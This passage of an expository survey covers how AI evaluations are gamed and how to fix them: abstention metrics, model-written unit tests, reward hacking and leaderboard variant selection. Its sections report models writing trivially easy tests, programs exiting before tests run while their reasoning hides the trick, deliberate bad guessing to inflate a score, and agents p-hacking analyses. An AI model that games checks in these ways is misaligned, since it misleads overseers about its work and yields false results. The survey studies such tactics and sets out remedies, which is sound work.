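The two general items required the response to be factually correct and to contain nothing unnecessary. They had little effect, probably because a response could fail both and still get credit for every other item on the list. In FORK, low precision reduces the value of all the recall. With β = 1.25, recall returned to 35.8% and precision was 49.0%.

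FORK's drawback was clearer on a separate benchmark of science questions, where its recall was 58.9% instead of 64.4%. Its win rate was still higher, at 67.1% compared with 16.1% for rubric recall.

As with the F1 for tool calls, the model cannot add items to the list, but it could pack several required points into one sentence. It would then have fewer sentences that might count as unnecessary, although one factual error would disqualify the whole sentence. The grader also judges necessity less reliably than factual correctness. Its judgements correlated with those of stronger models at 0.53 for necessity and 0.70 for factual correctness.

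### Accuracy and hallucination when a model may decline

A fixed list of questions prevents a model from adding filler, but the model may still be able to abstain. Suppose it answers C of N questions correctly and W incorrectly, and abstains on the rest. Şenol (2026), in *When Should LLMs Abstain?*, uses these measures:

- Accuracy on attempted questions is C/(C + W).
- Coverage is (C + W)/N, the share of questions that the model attempts.
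- The hallucination rate is W/N, the share of all questions that it answers incorrectly.
- Risk is W/(C + W), the share of its attempts that are wrong.

The hallucination rate is coverage multiplied by risk, so a model can lower it by abstaining at random. Random abstention does not change the expected accuracy on attempted questions, but abstaining on hard questions raises it. Amatya and colleagues tested a published model whose training had raised this accuracy on 500 short factual questions from 2.00% (9 correct of 449 attempted) to 5.71% (2 of 35).

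*KGHaluBench* (Robertson, Liang and colleagues, 2026) asked 25 models from 2024 and 2025 for short overviews of randomly chosen people, places and things. The benchmark first checks whether a response is similar enough to the subject's Wikipedia description. Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B both passed this check on 38.80% of questions, but Llama's hallucination rate was 30.00% and Gemma's was 58.67%, because Llama abstained on 31.20% of questions and Gemma on 2.53%. The table treats each passing response as correct and adds two stronger models.

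| Measure | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-2-9B | GPT-5-mini | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 68.8% | 97.5% | 50.3% | 99.7% |
| Right, share of all questions | 38.8% | 38.8% | 46.5% | 88.9% |
| Hallucination rate | 30.0% | 58.7% | 3.9% | 10.8% |
| Accuracy on attempted questions | 56.4% | 39.8% | 92.3% | 89.2% |
| Risk | 43.6% | 60.2% | 7.7% | 10.8% |
| Right minus wrong | 8.8% | −19.9% | 42.6% | 78.1% |

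A second check found that about half of the specific facts requested were wrong or missing in the responses counted as right, for both Llama and Gemma. The benchmark's main score takes those facts into account and gives an abstention a third of full credit. Llama scored 28.9% and Gemma 19.5%. Nearly all of that gap comes from the credit for abstaining, which adds about 10 points to Llama's score and 1 to Gemma's.

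Llama did better than Gemma on this first check, since it was right as often and wrong less often. GPT-5-mini and GPT-4.1 are harder to rank, because GPT-5-mini has a lower hallucination rate and higher accuracy on attempted questions but gave about half as many right answers.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain*, attribute such disagreements to how each measure scores an abstention. Accuracy over all questions scores it the same as a wrong answer, the hallucination rate scores it the same as a right answer, and right minus wrong scores it halfway between the two. Accuracy on attempted questions excludes abstentions, so it does not reflect the loss of coverage.

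### Comparing risk at equal coverage

One remedy is to compare models when they answer the same share of questions. This requires a confidence score for each answer. The evaluator keeps the answers whose confidence is above a threshold, then calculates coverage and risk. Repeating this at lower thresholds traces a risk–coverage curve.

Suppose a model gives four answers that are, from most to least confident, right, right, wrong and right. Its risk is 0% at 25% and 50% coverage, 33% at 75% coverage and 25% at full coverage. The area under the risk-coverage curve summarizes risk over all levels of coverage, and a smaller area is better.

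Even without confidence scores, the KGHaluBench figures limit what a fair comparison could show. To match Llama's coverage, Gemma would have to withhold answers to 28.67% of the questions. If it withheld answers at random, its risk would stay at 60.2%. If it withheld only wrong answers, it would have 38.80% right and 30.00% wrong, exactly Llama's record, so it cannot beat Llama at that coverage. At GPT-5-mini's coverage, GPT-4.1's risk would be between 0 and 10.8%, depending on how well it recognized its own mistakes, so it could be higher or lower than GPT-5-mini's 7.7%.

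Zhang and colleagues used this approach to find out what models learn when training rewards them for abstaining. They studied TruthRL, which gives +1 for a right answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for a wrong answer. Over nine combinations of model and question set, models trained with TruthRL had an average risk of 26.9%. At the same coverage, the untrained models had a risk of 31.3% when an outside program withheld the answers that varied most in meaning between repeated attempts.

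TruthRL was no better at choosing what to withhold. For each method, the untrained model had answered about 84% of the withheld questions incorrectly. TruthRL's advantage came from answering more questions correctly. Zhang and colleagues also trained the models for accuracy alone and let an outside program choose what to withhold, using confidence estimated from the model's internal activity. This lowered the average risk to 26.0%.

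Comparing models' risk at equal coverage assumes that their confidence scores put answers in a sensible order. A model gains nothing by lowering all its scores, because only the order matters. But the comparison does not determine how much coverage a user needs, and two models' risk-coverage curves can cross.

### Asking for a best guess after an abstention

An evaluator can also ask a model to guess when it abstains, to see whether it would have answered correctly. *I-CALM* (Zong, Li and colleagues, 2026) did this for every question that a model declined, then calculated the share of all wrong answers that the model had withheld and the share of all right answers that it had given. Its score, J, is the sum of the two shares minus 1. J is 1 if the model chooses perfectly when to answer, and averages 0 if it chooses at random.

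A model that refuses almost every question scores low on J. When Zong and colleagues told Meta-Llama-3-8B-Instruct to say "I don't know" if it was uncertain, it answered only 0.2% of questions. Of those answers, 12.1% were wrong, but J was 0.006. Their own prompt asked the model for its confidence, stated payoffs for right answers, wrong answers and abstentions, and added principles such as not making assumptions without evidence. With this prompt, the model answered 44.7% of questions and got 51.5% of those wrong, but J rose to 0.490.

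This method assumes that the model tries equally hard on the forced guesses. If training rewarded J, a model could raise it by guessing badly on purpose. For example, a model that could answer 60 of 100 questions correctly but abstains on 50 at random would withhold half of its right answers and half of its wrong ones, so J would be 0 if it guessed honestly. If it deliberately guessed wrong on all 50, it would have 30 right answers, none of them withheld, and 70 wrong ones, 50 of them withheld. J would then be 1 + 50/70 − 1, or 0.71. The trick would be visible in the error rate over all 100 questions, which would rise from 40% to 70%. Zong and colleagues also report this rate, and they did not train their models on J.

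### Charging for wrong answers

A simpler approach is to set the penalty for a wrong answer in advance. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai et al., 2025) argues that ordinary grading encourages guessing because an abstention earns no more than a mistake. It proposes giving 1 point for a right answer, 0 for an abstention and −t/(1 − t) for a wrong answer, and telling the model the value of t.

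A model with probability p of being right expects to score

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

by answering. This is greater than 0 when p(1 − t) > (1 − p)t, which simplifies to p > t. The model should therefore answer only when its confidence exceeds t. A threshold of 50% means that a mistake costs 1 point, while 75% means 3 points and 90% means 9.

The next table applies the rule to the four models from KGHaluBench, in points per 100 questions.

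| Threshold t | Cost of a wrong answer | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-2-9B | GPT-5-mini | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 38.8 | 38.8 | 46.5 | 88.9 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 8.8 | −19.9 | 42.6 | 78.1 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −51.2 | −137.2 | 34.8 | 56.5 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −231.2 | −489.2 | 11.6 | −8.4 |

GPT-4.1 ranks above GPT-5-mini until the penalty for a wrong answer reaches about six times the reward for a right one, which corresponds to a threshold of 86%. At a threshold of 75%, Llama and Gemma would both have scored higher by refusing every question. The models weren't told about these penalties, though, and might have abstained more if they had been.

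The same reasoning gives the threshold for any three payoffs. If a right answer earns a, an abstention b and a wrong answer c, answering pays when

p > (b − c)/(a − c).

The model whose attempted answers fell from 449 to 35 was trained with a reward of +2 for a correct answer, +1 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer. Under this reward, a model should abstain whenever its chance of being right is below two thirds, so one that gets about 2% of questions right should refuse nearly all of them. Accuracy on attempted questions made these refusals look like an improvement in knowledge.

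Models do not always respond to payoffs as the formula predicts. Zhang and colleagues retrained models on TruthRL with abstention rewards of −0.5, 0 and +0.5, which correspond to thresholds of 25%, 50% and 75%. In eight of nine settings, coverage varied by less than five percentage points across the three rewards. Stating payoffs in a prompt can also have little effect. When Zong and colleagues raised the stated penalty for a mistake from 1 to 100, the share of GPT-5 mini's answers that were wrong barely changed, from 41.8% to 42.5%. The model became more cautious when offered 40 points for abstaining and only 1 for a right answer, but it still gave 68% of its right answers. It would have scored far higher by never answering.

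The rule also works only when the list of questions is fixed. If it were applied to the claims in a biography, it would give a point for every safe claim, so a model could raise its total without limit by adding filler. If people or models can choose which questions to answer, as in some forecasting tournaments, their totals also depend on how many easy questions they find.

### When users want a model to abstain

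Many users would rather have no answer than a wrong one. Şenol compares a model that abstains to a physician who refers a patient to a specialist when the evidence is insufficient. Zong and colleagues argue that lower coverage is not a drawback in itself if the model withholds the answers most likely to be wrong. On this view, a benchmark that gives an abstention the same score as a mistake penalizes responsible behaviour.

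The objection is sound, but it does not show that every abstention is harmless. A referral helps the patient only if the physician could not have treated the case well, and the surgeons who declined very ill patients did so to protect their report cards. Robertson and colleagues warn that excessive abstention makes a model much less useful, and suggest that a model that declines to answer should tell users where to find reliable information.

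Şenol tested eleven models on 817 multiple-choice questions about common misconceptions. With ordinary step-by-step prompting, the models had to answer every question, and 13.1% of their answers were wrong. A second prompt asked them to list the information they needed, rate their confidence in it, and abstain if the average rating was below 0.90. With this prompt, the share of all questions answered incorrectly fell to 8.9%, and accuracy on attempted questions rose from 86.9% to 89.7%.

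However, the share of all questions answered correctly fell from 86.9% to about 78.6%. Per 100 questions, the models gave about 8.3 fewer right answers and 4.2 fewer wrong ones. The second prompt is better only for users to whom a wrong answer does more harm than about two right answers do good, which corresponds to a threshold of roughly two thirds. It might suit a hospital that can refer uncertain cases to a specialist, but might not suit someone looking for ideas to check later.

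## Tests and analyses that the agent writes or selects itself

Some coding models write the tests for their own programs, and data-analysis agents often choose which of many possible results to report. Both can raise their scores by choosing easy tests or lucky results, even when every test and calculation is correct.

### Why a pass rate favours easy tests

Programmers check a function with unit tests, each pairing an input with the expected output. In training, a coding model's reward is often the share of tests that its program passes. Good tests take a lot of work to write, and even curated benchmarks typically have only three to five per problem, as Wang, Yan and colleagues note in *Code-A1* (2026). Several research groups have therefore trained models to write tests as well as programs.

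Suppose a model writes a sorting function that wrongly drops duplicates, turning 3, 1, 3 into 1, 3. If the model then writes ten tests, the function passes all of them when none contains duplicates, but only half when five do. A model rewarded for passing its own tests therefore gains by leaving duplicates out. Requiring every test to be correct doesn't help, because the ten tests without duplicates are correct.

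A separate reward for writing tests can have the same flaw. If a test earns a point whenever every correct program passes it, it earns that point even if nearly every incorrect program passes too. Easy tests are also safer to write, because the model is less likely to get the expected output wrong.

### Rewarding tests that separate right from wrong programs

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Co-Evolving LLM Coder and Unit Tester via Reinforcement Learning*, derived a better reward from one common use of generated tests. A model writes several programs and several tests, and keeps the program that passes the most tests. A useful test is therefore one that correct programs pass more often than wrong ones. The method, CURE, rewards tests according to

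μ = p_u(1 − p_01) − (1 − p_u)p_00.

Here p_u is the probability that a generated test is correct, p_01 is the probability that a wrong program passes a correct test, and p_00 is the probability that a wrong program passes a wrong test. CURE assumes that a correct program passes every correct test and fails every wrong one. A correct program then passes a generated test with probability p_u, and a wrong program passes it with probability p_u × p_01 + (1 − p_u) × p_00. μ is the first probability minus the second.

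The table uses invented values to compare four kinds of test.

| Kind of test | p_u | p_01 | p_00 | μ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial: every program passes | 1 | 1 | n/a | 0 |
| Easy | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.04 |
| Discriminating | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.54 |
| Often wrong in the same way as the programs | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.90 | −0.10 |

A reward based on p_u alone would rank the trivial test first and the discriminating test third. If μ is positive, a correct program outscores a wrong one with probability at least about 1 − e^(−μ²m/8), where m is the number of tests. This bound reaches 95% with about 80 of the discriminating tests or about 16,000 of the easy ones. If μ is negative, adding tests makes the choice of program worse.

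During training, the model writes 16 programs and 16 tests for each problem. A program counts as correct if it passes all the tests supplied with the problem. If all the correct programs pass a generated test, the test earns a point for each wrong program that fails it. Otherwise, it loses a point for each wrong program that passes it. With six correct programs and ten wrong ones, a test that every program passes earns 0, and a test that all the correct programs pass and eight of the wrong ones fail earns 8. The reward for writing programs depends only on the supplied tests, so the model can't increase it by writing easy tests.

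CURE raised the accuracy of two Qwen2.5 models' tests by an average of 37.8 percentage points. The models' programs were correct 5.3 points more often on a single attempt, and 9.0 points more often when generated tests were used to choose among 16 programs. In a comparison run, the researchers rewarded a test based only on whether all correct programs passed it. Wrong programs then passed correct tests 42.2% of the time, compared with 36.5% under CURE's reward. The simpler reward produced easier tests, but they did not become trivial within the run's 100 rounds.

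CURE needs tests from outside, but not correct programs. In a further experiment, tests written by a CURE-trained model replaced outside tests in training another model, with similar gains. However, the model that wrote those tests had learned from outside tests.

### Rewarding tests for information

In *Information-Gain Rewards over Diversity-Pruned Tests*, Nunez and Najafirad (2026) instead grade each of 16 programs by the share of outside tests it passes. Their method, CoVer, then rewards a generated test for its mutual information with those grades, which is how much the test's result reduces uncertainty about a program's grade.

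Suppose eight programs pass all the outside tests and eight pass half of them. A generated test that only the better eight pass provides 1 bit of information. A test that only two of the weaker programs fail provides about 0.14 bits, and one that every program passes provides none. A test that only the weaker programs pass would also provide 1 bit, so CoVer gives no reward unless better programs tend to pass. Grades are useful early in training, when almost no program passes every outside test and a right-or-wrong label would hardly vary.

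A model can also write many versions of the same test. CoVer generates 32 tests and keeps 16, favouring those with different inputs and different patterns of passes and failures. Under Nunez and Najafirad's formula, 16 tests whose results have an average correlation of 0.5 are worth only about two independent tests.

The table shows average accuracy on five coding benchmarks for versions of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

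| Training | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 30.2% |
| Writing programs only, with outside tests | 33.5% |
| Also writing tests, with the simple pass reward | 33.9% |
| CURE | 34.5% |
| CoVer without removing similar tests | 34.3% |
| CoVer | 35.9% |

Outside tests alone could therefore provide more than half of CoVer's 5.8-point gain. Learning to write tests added 2.4 points with the information reward and 0.4 with the simple reward. Two independent CoVer runs differed by 0.6 points, so the 0.4-point gain may be due to chance. A 14-billion-parameter model gained 7.1 points and scored 0.8 points higher than CURE. CoVer needs at least one outside test for every training problem.

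### Giving programs and tests to opposed models

In CURE and CoVer, the model writes tests from the problem description without seeing the program. Seeing the program would help it target specific bugs, but a model rewarded for writing both code and tests could also use that knowledge to write tests that miss its own bugs. Wang, Yan and colleagues instead trained two separate models for Code-A1. The code model gets a higher reward when its program passes the tests, and the test model, which can read the program, gets a higher reward when the program fails.

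Code-A1 requires its test model to write exactly five tests per response, so the model cannot write just one safe test or a huge number of them. Code-A1 then checks the tests against a known correct solution, corrects wrong expected outputs, and discards duplicates and tests that cause errors.

Half of the test model's reward is the share of its tests that were valid as written, and half is their difficulty. On a problem with no recorded earlier failures, difficulty is the share of tests that the program fails. The reward for five valid tests is therefore 0.5 if the program passes them all and 0.8 if it fails three. Rewarding validity alone led the test model to settle on trivial tests, and rewarding difficulty alone made training unstable.

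Code-A1 also keeps a list of tests that earlier programs failed, and removes a test once the code model can pass it. For problems with such a list, half of the code model's reward comes from the old tests, so it cannot get the full reward just by passing easy new ones. In one case, the code model had to find sets of three numbers with a given property. Its program passed the human-written tests even though it mishandled repeated answers. The test model eventually exposed the bug with lists such as −2, 1, 1, 1, 1.

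The table shows average accuracy on three coding benchmarks.

| Model size | Before training | Human-written tests | One model in both roles | Code-A1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 51.2% | 56.2% | 55.9% | 57.0% |
| 3 billion | 60.8% | 65.1% | 64.7% | 66.2% |
| 7 billion | 68.4% | 70.4% | 70.4% | 70.7% |

Code-A1's lead over human-written tests was about one point at most. Its main advantage is that people don't have to write the tests, although it still needs a correct solution to each of its 9,688 training problems. When the tests were written without reading the program, the smallest model's accuracy fell to 55.0%, below the result with human-written tests.

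### Writing easy tests to earn a later reward

A model can learn to write easy tests even when the reward for writing them doesn't depend on whether its program passes. In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) asked Gemini 1.5 Flash to write ten tests and then a program. The model earned up to 1 point for writing valid and correct tests, but nothing for covering the whole problem. It earned up to 1 more point for passing the tests with its program, and received small penalties for writing too few tests or too much code.

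Ordinary reinforcement learning credits the test-writing step with both rewards. If thorough tests lead to a program that passes half of them, the total is 1.5, while easy tests can bring it to 2. The model learned to write correct but overly simple tests, such as sets in which every test had the same expected output. Its reward rose, but its programs did badly on separate, high-quality tests.

MONA, short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", trains each step only on its own reward. Thorough and easy tests then both earn a reward of 1, so training does not favor easy ones. In ten runs of each method, models trained with MONA earned less measured reward but wrote programs that did better on the separate tests. Models in both groups tried easy tests during training, but MONA did not reinforce them.

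The experiment was artificial in one respect, because the researchers told the model to act as a bad programmer so that training had room to improve it. MONA gives the model no reason to write thorough tests unless the first reward includes coverage. It also cannot stop single-step tricks, such as a program that looks up the expected output of each test.

### Programs that exit before their tests run

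A program can also avoid failing tests by stopping them from running. Testing software often runs the program and records each failure as it occurs. If the program ends the test run early and signals success, the record contains no failures. A scorer that looks only for failures will give the program a perfect score.

MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) found in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* that training on coding tasks can bring out such tricks in a model that already has information about how the testing software works. According to Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026) in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, MacDiarmid and colleagues also observed misaligned reasoning behind final responses that appeared safe.

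Hu and colleagues reproduced the early exit and two related tricks in four open models. The models first trained on documents about the testing software, then practised on coding problems with a scorer that the tricks could fool. All four came to pass more often under this scorer than under a stricter one. Gemma-3-12B and Llama-3.1-8B relied mainly on early exits, and their written reasoning almost always hid or disguised the tricks. In a separate experiment, prompts that described and prohibited the tricks delayed and reduced their use but did not prevent it.

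Other models sometimes copied the behaviour. After seeing five passing programs from the trained Gemma model, Gemini 3.1 Pro used one of the tricks in 28.0% of its own programs, and GPT-5.5 did so in 0.2%.

The remedy is a fixed-set mean, which requires a recorded result for every assigned test and counts a missing one as a failure. The strict scorer in these experiments calls the program's function on each input from outside and compares the returned value with the expected one. A program that exits early returns no value, so it fails. The Qwen models earned most of their passes under the strict scorer by memorizing expected outputs, and preventing that requires tests the model has not seen.

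### Agents that choose which analysis to report

An agent that analyses data chooses which people to include, which outcome to measure and which statistical model to use. These choices make up a specification. Researchers often summarize the result with a p-value, the probability of getting a result at least as extreme if there were no real effect. By convention, a p-value of 0.05 or less is called "significant". When there is no real effect, a single test planned in advance will therefore give a significant result about 5% of the time, and an agent that runs 20 independent tests has a 64% chance of getting at least one.

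In *Inference After Coding Agents*, Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich (2026) gave four leading agents simulated data with no real effects and asked for a compelling finding. The agents reported significant results 54% to 98% of the time. An analyst who reported the best of several independent tests would need about 15 tests to reach 54% and about 76 to reach 98%.

An agent can search for significant results without producing the cluster of p-values just below 0.05 that is a familiar warning sign in human research. If the agent stops at the first significant result, its tests are independent and there are no real effects, its reported p-values will be spread evenly between 0 and 0.05. If it reports the smallest of many p-values, the reported values will be concentrated near zero, the pattern that Gunsilius and colleagues describe. A cluster just below 0.05 is more likely when an agent adjusts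 a nearly significant analysis until it becomes significant.

Reviewers may find nothing wrong with the analysis an agent chooses. In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026) gave agents the same data and questions but opposing prior beliefs, for example about whether immigration reduces support for the welfare state. Each agent fitted 100 statistical models over ten rounds and reported one. Agents with opposing beliefs tended to reach opposing conclusions. The gap between their conclusions was almost zero in the first round, grew as they explored, and widened again when they chose which model to report. On the immigration question, a smaller gap remained even after the researchers shuffled the data to remove any real relationship.

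An AI reviewer found no major errors in 137 of the 160 reports, or 86%. Human experts reviewed a sample of 40 reports, and most of them agreed that 31, or 78%, had no major errors. The reviewers saw only a summary of the chosen analysis, so they could not judge how the agent had selected it. Each agent's search took about 15 minutes and cost $1.68. Miao and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4.6 for the main experiment. Gunsilius and colleagues report that newer models seem to resist this kind of steering.

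Agents can also suggest selective analyses to people who want good news. *Learnings and Pitfalls from AI-Assisted A/B Experimentation at Scale* (Daley, Gorbachev and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that Meta built to help employees interpret A/B tests, which compare versions of a product. Ordinary code calculates every number the agent reports, but in some sessions the agent recommended removing days with unfavourable results. Employees sometimes got such help by asking for any seven-day period with a significant result, or for a valid reason to exclude a particular date. A four-week experiment contains 22 seven-day periods. Daley and colleagues don't report how often the agent suggested such analyses.

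Meta now audits completed sessions for searches across metrics and dates, exclusions added after the fact, and experiments extended after someone has seen the results (a form of optional stopping). Employees can still explore the data freely to find faults, but they are supposed to base launch decisions on metrics, success criteria and a duration fixed before the experiment.

### Fixing the analysis in advance

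In preregistration, researchers publish their hypotheses and analysis plan before they collect data, so they cannot choose a plan based on the results it gives. An agent's preregistered plan has to fix the sample, outcome, exclusions, statistical model and stopping rule, and someone has to check that the agent followed it.

Agents sometimes run more analyses than they planned. *Do AI Coding Agents Homogenize Research?* (2026) found that Claude Code ran 2.6 times as many specifications as it had planned, while human teams ran 1.8 times as many. Codex ran about as many as planned on average, although individual runs varied widely. Extra analyses can be useful checks, but they also give the analyst more results to choose from.

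Because each version of an experiment on AI agents costs little to run, researchers can also try many versions and then preregister one that gives a favourable result. In *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, Vaccaro (2026) simulated 2,430 versions of an experiment on whether an irrelevant number influences a language model's estimates. The effect ranged from strongly positive to strongly negative, depending on the version. Vaccaro's template therefore asks researchers to disclose which models and prompts they tried before preregistering.

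*Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (Thomas, Gligorić and Shah, 2026) proposes a stronger safeguard for studies that use a language model to label data. Researchers preregister the prompts, the settings and a rule for which future models qualify. They then run the study on the first qualifying model released afterwards, so they cannot have tuned their prompts to it.

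Thomas and colleagues tested this on two tasks where there was no real effect to find. In one, models had to identify AI-written text among peer reviews from 2020, before such text was common. In the other, they judged which of two days' meals had fewer calories. When a prompt and its settings produced a false effect on one model, the effect did not carry over to the next model in 73.9% of cases on the first task and 72.7% on the second. In a preregistered test on a new model, six of seven false effects did not carry over.

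The result for meals is weaker than it looks. The researchers counted a false effect whenever a model chose the second day in at least 53% of pairs, but a model guessing at random on 100 pairs would reach that threshold about 31% of the time. Some of the false effects may therefore have been due to chance and would have disappeared even without the safeguard.

### Correcting for the agent's search

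If nobody fixed the analysis in advance, it may still be possible to correct the p-value afterwards. Agents often try to do this by adjusting for the number of tests they ran. Gunsilius and colleagues show that this adjustment is not enough, because the agent also used the data to decide which tests to run.

Their method measures how much the agent's choice depends on favourable results. It runs the chosen analysis on many random subsamples of the data, and separates those with a p-value no larger than the reported one from the rest. It then restarts the agent on subsamples from each group and records how often it chooses the same analysis. If u is the reported p-value, and a₁ and a₀ are the frequencies in the favourable and unfavourable groups, the corrected p-value is

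u a₁ / (u a₁ + (1 − u) a₀).

For example, suppose the reported p-value is 0.03, and the agent chooses the same analysis on 60% of favourable subsamples and 25% of the others. The corrected p-value is 0.018/(0.018 + 0.2425), or about 0.069, which is no longer significant. If the two frequencies are equal, the p-value doesn't change.

In simulations, the correction brought the rate of false findings close to 5%. On real data about immigration and welfare, GPT-6-Luna was 2.42 times as likely to choose its original analysis when the result was significant, although it had explicitly tried to limit its search. On data about the minimum wage, Claude Sonnet 5.5 kept choosing the same specification.

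The correction requires many runs of the agent and works only if the agent chooses the same analysis reasonably often, which is less likely with an open-ended request. It also assumes that the agent describes its analysis accurately and that the data consist of independent units, which excludes most time series. It corrects only for the agent's choices, so if a person sees a disappointing result and asks for a different date range, as Meta's employees did, rerunning the agent cannot reproduce that decision.

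Miao and colleagues propose a different check, the m-value: the probability that another plausible analysis of the same data would give a result at least as extreme as the reported one. They estimate it by having agents with different prompts analyse the data. In an earlier study of human researchers, 13.5% of the reported analyses gave results in the most extreme 5% of the plausible range. Gunsilius and colleagues object that the m-value depends on which prompts the evaluator includes. The m-value can show that an analysis is unusual, but not whether the data support its conclusion.

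## Observations from leaderboards, forecasting tournaments and road tests

A company on a public leaderboard can choose which of several models to publish, much as a data-analysis agent chooses which analysis to report. Forecasters choose which questions to answer, and makers of self-driving cars choose where to test them. Outsiders can often see that a company or person could make such choices, but they rarely see the unpublished results, the score a fair sample would have given, or the motive.

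### Private tests before a public launch

Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena and then LMArena, is a website where people type a request, compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. It ranks models with the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each model j a strength R_j and sets the probability that j beats k at

exp(R_j) / (exp(R_j) + exp(R_k)).

Arena finds the model strengths that best fit the votes and converts them to a scale like chess ratings, where a 100-point lead means winning about 64% of votes. The method assumes that the votes on each model are an unbiased sample, which is not true if a company tests several variants and publishes only the one with the highest score. The same optimistic selection inflated averages in the bandit experiments.

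Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, collected 5,864 battles from the site between January and March 2025 and asked the unnamed models who had trained them. They identified 27 private variants from Meta shortly before Llama 4 was released, along with 10 from Google and 7 from Amazon, but none from academic labs. The abstract of the conference version adds that the company with 27 variants then released a model that ranked second. The researchers never saw the variants' scores, so they could not measure how much Meta gained. Most of the researchers work at Cohere, whose own models compete on Arena.

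"The Leaderboard Illusion" uses a simulation and real submissions to Chatbot Arena to estimate how much a company can gain by testing several variants of a model and publishing only the best score. In the simulation, testing 20 variants raised the best score by about 50 points, although a summary in the same paper gives about 100 points for ten variants. In the real submissions, two identical copies of Aya-Vision-8B scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of Aya-Vision-32B scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them. Publishing the higher score instead of one chosen at random gains half the gap on average, which is 8.5 points for the 8B pair and 19 for the 32B pair. Each 8B score had a margin of error of about 20 points, so chance can easily produce a 17-point gap between identical models, and a company can benefit from it by publishing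 the higher score.

In *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, LMArena objected that the researchers' original simulation used an arbitrary spread of scores that did not reflect Arena's data. LMArena calculated that choosing the best of 50 variants after 3,000 votes adds about 11 points, and that the effect fades as new votes arrive. Its figure is a plausible estimate of the effect of luck alone. With 3,000 votes in evenly matched battles, a score has a standard error of about 6 points, so the best of 50 identical models would average about 14 points too high.

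The gain can be much larger if the variants differ in true quality. Suppose their true scores have a standard deviation of 25 points and testing adds random error with a standard deviation of 10. The highest-scoring of 20 variants will then appear about 50 points above the average variant. About 43 of those points are real, and only the other 7 are luck that new votes would remove.

LMArena argues that any substantial gain must come from a better model, and that a good benchmark should help companies find their best one. Users do prefer a variant with a real 43-point lead. But a company that tests only one variant doesn't get the same chance to find one, and the variant Arena's users like most may not be best for other purposes. The listed model can also differ from the released one, as it did with Llama 4. In an April 2025 statement quoted by Willison (2025), Arena wrote that Meta should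 have made it clearer that its listed model was customized for human preference.

Under Arena's current rules, set out in *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, companies can still test several variants before release and receive the results privately. If a company then releases a tested model, Arena marks the model's score as preliminary until it has collected enough new votes. LMArena introduced this label on 18 September 2025, according to its *Leaderboard Changelog*. A company can withdraw a private variant during testing, but nobody can stop the test of a public model once it has begun. For early public releases, the company must confirm in writing that the tested model is the one it will release. The 30 April version of the rules, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), had the same provisions.

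Under these rules, companies can no longer choose when a public test stops, but they can still select among privately tested variants. Singh and colleagues had also asked for a published limit on private variants, such as three at a time, and permanent publication of every score, but the rules include neither. New votes reduce the effect of a lucky score, but some of it remains if Arena pools them with the old votes. For example, if 3,000 test votes put a model 14 points too high, adding 3,000 new votes would still leave it about 7 points too high.

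### How many hidden variants a lead can survive

Companies can also select among private variants on leaderboards that score models on fixed sets of questions. Yang and Chen (2026), in *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, calculated how many hidden variants a company could have tested before its published lead stopped being convincing. They examined 394 leads between neighbouring models from different providers on the Open LLM Leaderboard. Of these, 391 were too small to be statistically significant even if the company had tested only one model. The median lead was 0.17 standard errors.

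The first-placed model led by 2.61 standard errors. A single model no better than its rival would get such a lead about 0.45% of the time. With 11 such hidden variants, the chance that at least one would get it is at most 11 × 0.45%, or just under 5%, however similar the variants are, so the lead is still significant at the 5% level.

Variants of one model tend to fail on the same questions, so testing more of them raises the best score by luck less than testing unrelated models would. If the scores of every pair of variants correlate at 0.56 or more, the lead holds after allowing for up to 17 variants. For 27 variants, the number that Singh and colleagues counted for Meta on Arena, the correlation must be at least 0.69, or 0.85 after further allowance for selection effects in the estimates. Nobody outside the company can check that correlation, because the losing variants are private.

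The calculation does not estimate how many variants a company tested. It also excludes variants that a company builds after seeing how earlier ones scored. Yang and Chen suggest that leaderboard operators ask companies how many variants they tested and request a record of how they finalized the set before seeing any results.

### Public copies of the same model

A company that publishes several nearly identical models can advertise the one with the highest score, and collecting new votes does not prevent this because each model collects its own. Hays, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas*, simulated this using Arena's scores from 1 January 2026 as the models' true strengths. Some models gained seven or more places from a single extra copy, and the gains were larger in categories with 30 or fewer votes for each pair of models. Places are easy to gain because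 the models are so close, with the first-placed model winning only 58% of its battles against the twentieth. The simulation does not show that any company has done this.

Their remedy requires each company to rank its own models. Arena would then lower a model's score if any model the company ranked above it had scored less. Suppose a company submits two identical copies, which receive 1,052 and 1,069. If the company ranked the 1,069 copy higher, both scores stand; otherwise, both copies get 1,052. The company cannot know in advance which copy will score higher, so its best score averages 1,060.5, the same as for a single copy.

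The remedy works less well when a company misjudges its models, because a weak model at the top of its list pulls down a stronger one. A company may also rank its models dishonestly to protect an open model that could win its own category. Hays and colleagues therefore propose a version that enforces the company's ranking only between models whose confidence intervals overlap.

### Scores that counted only what followed a mistake

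A leaderboard can also accidentally let models control how many cases they are scored on. Arena ranks agents on several signals from real sessions, and until 30 September 2026 its steerability score measured only whether a model fixed a mistake right after a user corrected it. Models could therefore earn credit only after making a mistake, and making more mistakes gave them more chances to earn it. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* records that the score now covers every turn that Arena can judge.

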